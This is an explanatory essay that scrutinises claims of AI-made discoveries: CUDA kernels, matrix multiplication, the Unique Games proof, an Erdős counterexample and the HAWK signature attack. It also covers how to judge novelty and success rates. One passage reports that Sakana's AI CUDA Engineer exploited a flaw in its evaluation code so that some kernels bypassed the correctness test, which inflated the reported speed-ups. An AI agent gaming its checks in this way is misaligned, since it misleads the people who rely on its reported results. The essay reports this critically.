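The first two rows cover results for which nobody knew of comparable earlier work when the AI produced them. If the rows don't overlap, people later found such work for 24 of 81, or 30%. Further searches can only raise that share for these results, by moving problems from the first row to the second. According to the survey, the list includes partial, incorrect and unverified results.

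### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released an agent that rewrites PyTorch code as kernels, small programs written directly for Nvidia's GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented it as the first comprehensive system to do this automatically. The company claimed the agent's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

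Outsiders who tried the kernels soon disputed the claimed speed-ups. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* mentions one user who measured a threefold slowdown. Import AI (2025) reports that the agent had exploited a fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness test. Sakana apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper and its results. Its statement appears in an updated news story, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The original figures were therefore no longer reliable evidence for any particular speed-up.

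The correction dealt with the tests, not the baseline PyTorch code, so we can't tell from it how much a slow baseline added to the reported speedup. If the user who found the slowdown timed the kernel against the same PyTorch code, the baseline did not contribute to the error in that case, though it can matter a lot for kernels that do work.

Suppose a calculation has five simple steps, and moving the data in and out of memory takes nearly all the time. Plain PyTorch runs the steps separately, so it reads and writes the data five times. A kernel that does all five steps at once reads and writes the data only once, so it is about five times as fast. But PyTorch has a compiler that can often merge such steps automatically, and the same kernel might be no faster than the compiled code.

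Researchers have since made these comparisons stricter. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for AI-written kernels, adds better tasks, more robust tests and guidance on whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. The hardware itself provides one plausibility check. If a calculation has to move 1 gigabyte and the chip moves at most 2,000 gigabytes a second, no program can finish in under half a millisecond. If PyTorch takes 2 milliseconds, a claimed speed-up of more than 4 must be a mistake. (These numbers are invented.)

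That check catches impossible claims, but it doesn't show whether the PyTorch code was a fair baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* addressed this by tracing most of the inflation in reported speed-ups to a difference in number formats. GPT-5.6's fully verified kernels had a median speed-up of 1.235 times, which is probably a better guide to what such agents achieve than Sakana's figure of 10 to 100 times.

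### Multiplying 4×4 matrices in 48 steps

Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May that its evolutionary search system, AlphaEvolve, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49. The announcement called this 49-multiplication algorithm the best previously known "in this setting".

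Critics pointed out that people had needed no more than 48 multiplications for over fifty years. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* cites a method by Shmuel Winograd and an improvement on it that Abraham Waksman published in 1970, which takes only 46. Winograd's method uses this identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Here the a's come from a row of the first matrix and the b's from a column of the second. Each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two sums of this form, and each sum needs one new multiplication, which makes 32 multiplications. The product a₁a₂ depends only on the row, so it can be computed once and reused across the row, and b₁b₂ can be reused down its column in the same way. The four rows need eight such products and the four columns another eight, which brings the total to 48 multiplications.

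The identity works only if a₂b₂ equals b₂a₂, which is true of ordinary and complex numbers but generally not of matrices. A program can multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices by dividing each into a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, dividing each block the same way, and continuing for five levels. AlphaEvolve's method then takes 48⁵ multiplications, or about 255 million, compared with 282 million for Strassen's. Winograd's and Waksman's methods can't be applied to the blocks, because the blocks are themselves matrices and the order of multiplication matters.

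DeepMind's claim holds for methods that also work on blocks, and Strassen's 49 multiplications was the right record for those. The claim is false for a single pair of 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which is how many readers would understand the announcement. A mathematician could have corrected the announcement by adding a clause that limited the claim to methods that work on blocks.

The new method also needs 1/2 and the square root of −1, which Strassen's doesn't, so it doesn't work in every number system. In the system with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, DeepMind had already found a method with 47 multiplications. Other researchers have since found a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need the square root of −1.

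Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program either. According to the same critique, AlphaEvolve's method uses 1,264 additions and Strassen's uses 318, before either is simplified. AlphaEvolve's result is still a real but narrow mathematical advance.

### Problems that experts knew were open

The Unique Games Conjecture had a much more reliable status than most problems on Bloom's list. If true, it implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. Computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in every case. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as they had known each other.

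Other specialists were also still working on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof. They would almost certainly have known if a proof had already been published.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson noted the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. This lack of understanding makes the proof harder to learn from but doesn't affect whether it is correct.

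One Erdős problem was similarly well established as unsolved. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced a counterexample in May 2026, with comments from nine leading mathematicians who had examined it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, but that doesn't affect whether it was first.

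### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Experts had reviewed it for two years, through two rounds of the government's selection process. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

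HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recover hidden structure in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if somebody could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. The model found one, which cut the expected computation needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended.

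The attack runs from start to finish, so anyone can easily test whether it recovers a key. HAWK's designers, who had good reason to look for a mistake, helped verify the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). They then withdrew the scheme, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

It is less clear how much human effort had failed to find the attack. Two years of review doesn't mean two years of full-time work, and Anthropic doesn't say how many hours experts spent. Late discoveries also happen without AI. In an earlier round of the same standards effort, a candidate called SIKE turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The model found something reviewers had missed, but that doesn't show how long an expert with the same idea would have needed.

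Anthropic's other main result was harder to verify. The model made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack needs far too much data for anyone to run it, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The size of the speed-up depends on how running time is measured. It is also relative to an earlier attack, so improving that attack would shrink it, just as tuning a baseline kernel shrinks the speed-up of a new one.

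### Why a proof needs no tuned baseline

An agent's lead on a benchmark can disappear when someone tunes the older method used as the baseline. A correct proof involves no such comparison, so the main thing to check is whether it is new. For example, if nobody had settled the Unique Games Conjecture before October 2026, later work on older techniques can't change who settled it first.

The 50 answers to misread Erdős problems show that people have to check whether a proof answers the right question, as well as whether the result is new. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement somebody entered, but not that this statement is the one mathematicians cared about or that nobody had proved it before.

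How much effort people have put into a problem also matters when its proof is used as evidence that AI has overtaken mathematicians. Unlike the Unique Games Conjecture, an obscure problem that hardly anyone has tried might have taken a specialist only an hour to solve, which makes it much like an untuned baseline. Feng and colleagues believe the right expert could easily have answered any of their open questions, except perhaps Problem 1051.

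### What case reports leave out

These cases show that a company can mistake a forgotten result for a new one, or compare its result with the wrong record, but not how often this happens. Companies choose which successes to announce, and outsiders check the most surprising claims first, so neither the successes nor the failures are a fair sample. Feng and colleagues similarly complain that people who claim AI is accelerating science usually cite cases where it saved time and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers or looking for earlier solutions.

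According to *From Solvers to Research*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published 372 groups of results, including the Unique Games proof. Even a release this large doesn't provide a success rate, because OpenAI selected and combined the results, and one group may contain several theorems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a shared sign error.

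Calculating a success rate requires a fixed list of problems and a count of the failures. A second DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. The first team's result was 4 out of 700, or 0.6%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the second team tried only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. The 0.6% also isn't quite a success rate on unsolved problems, because at least nine of the 700 already had solutions and nobody knows how many of the others do.
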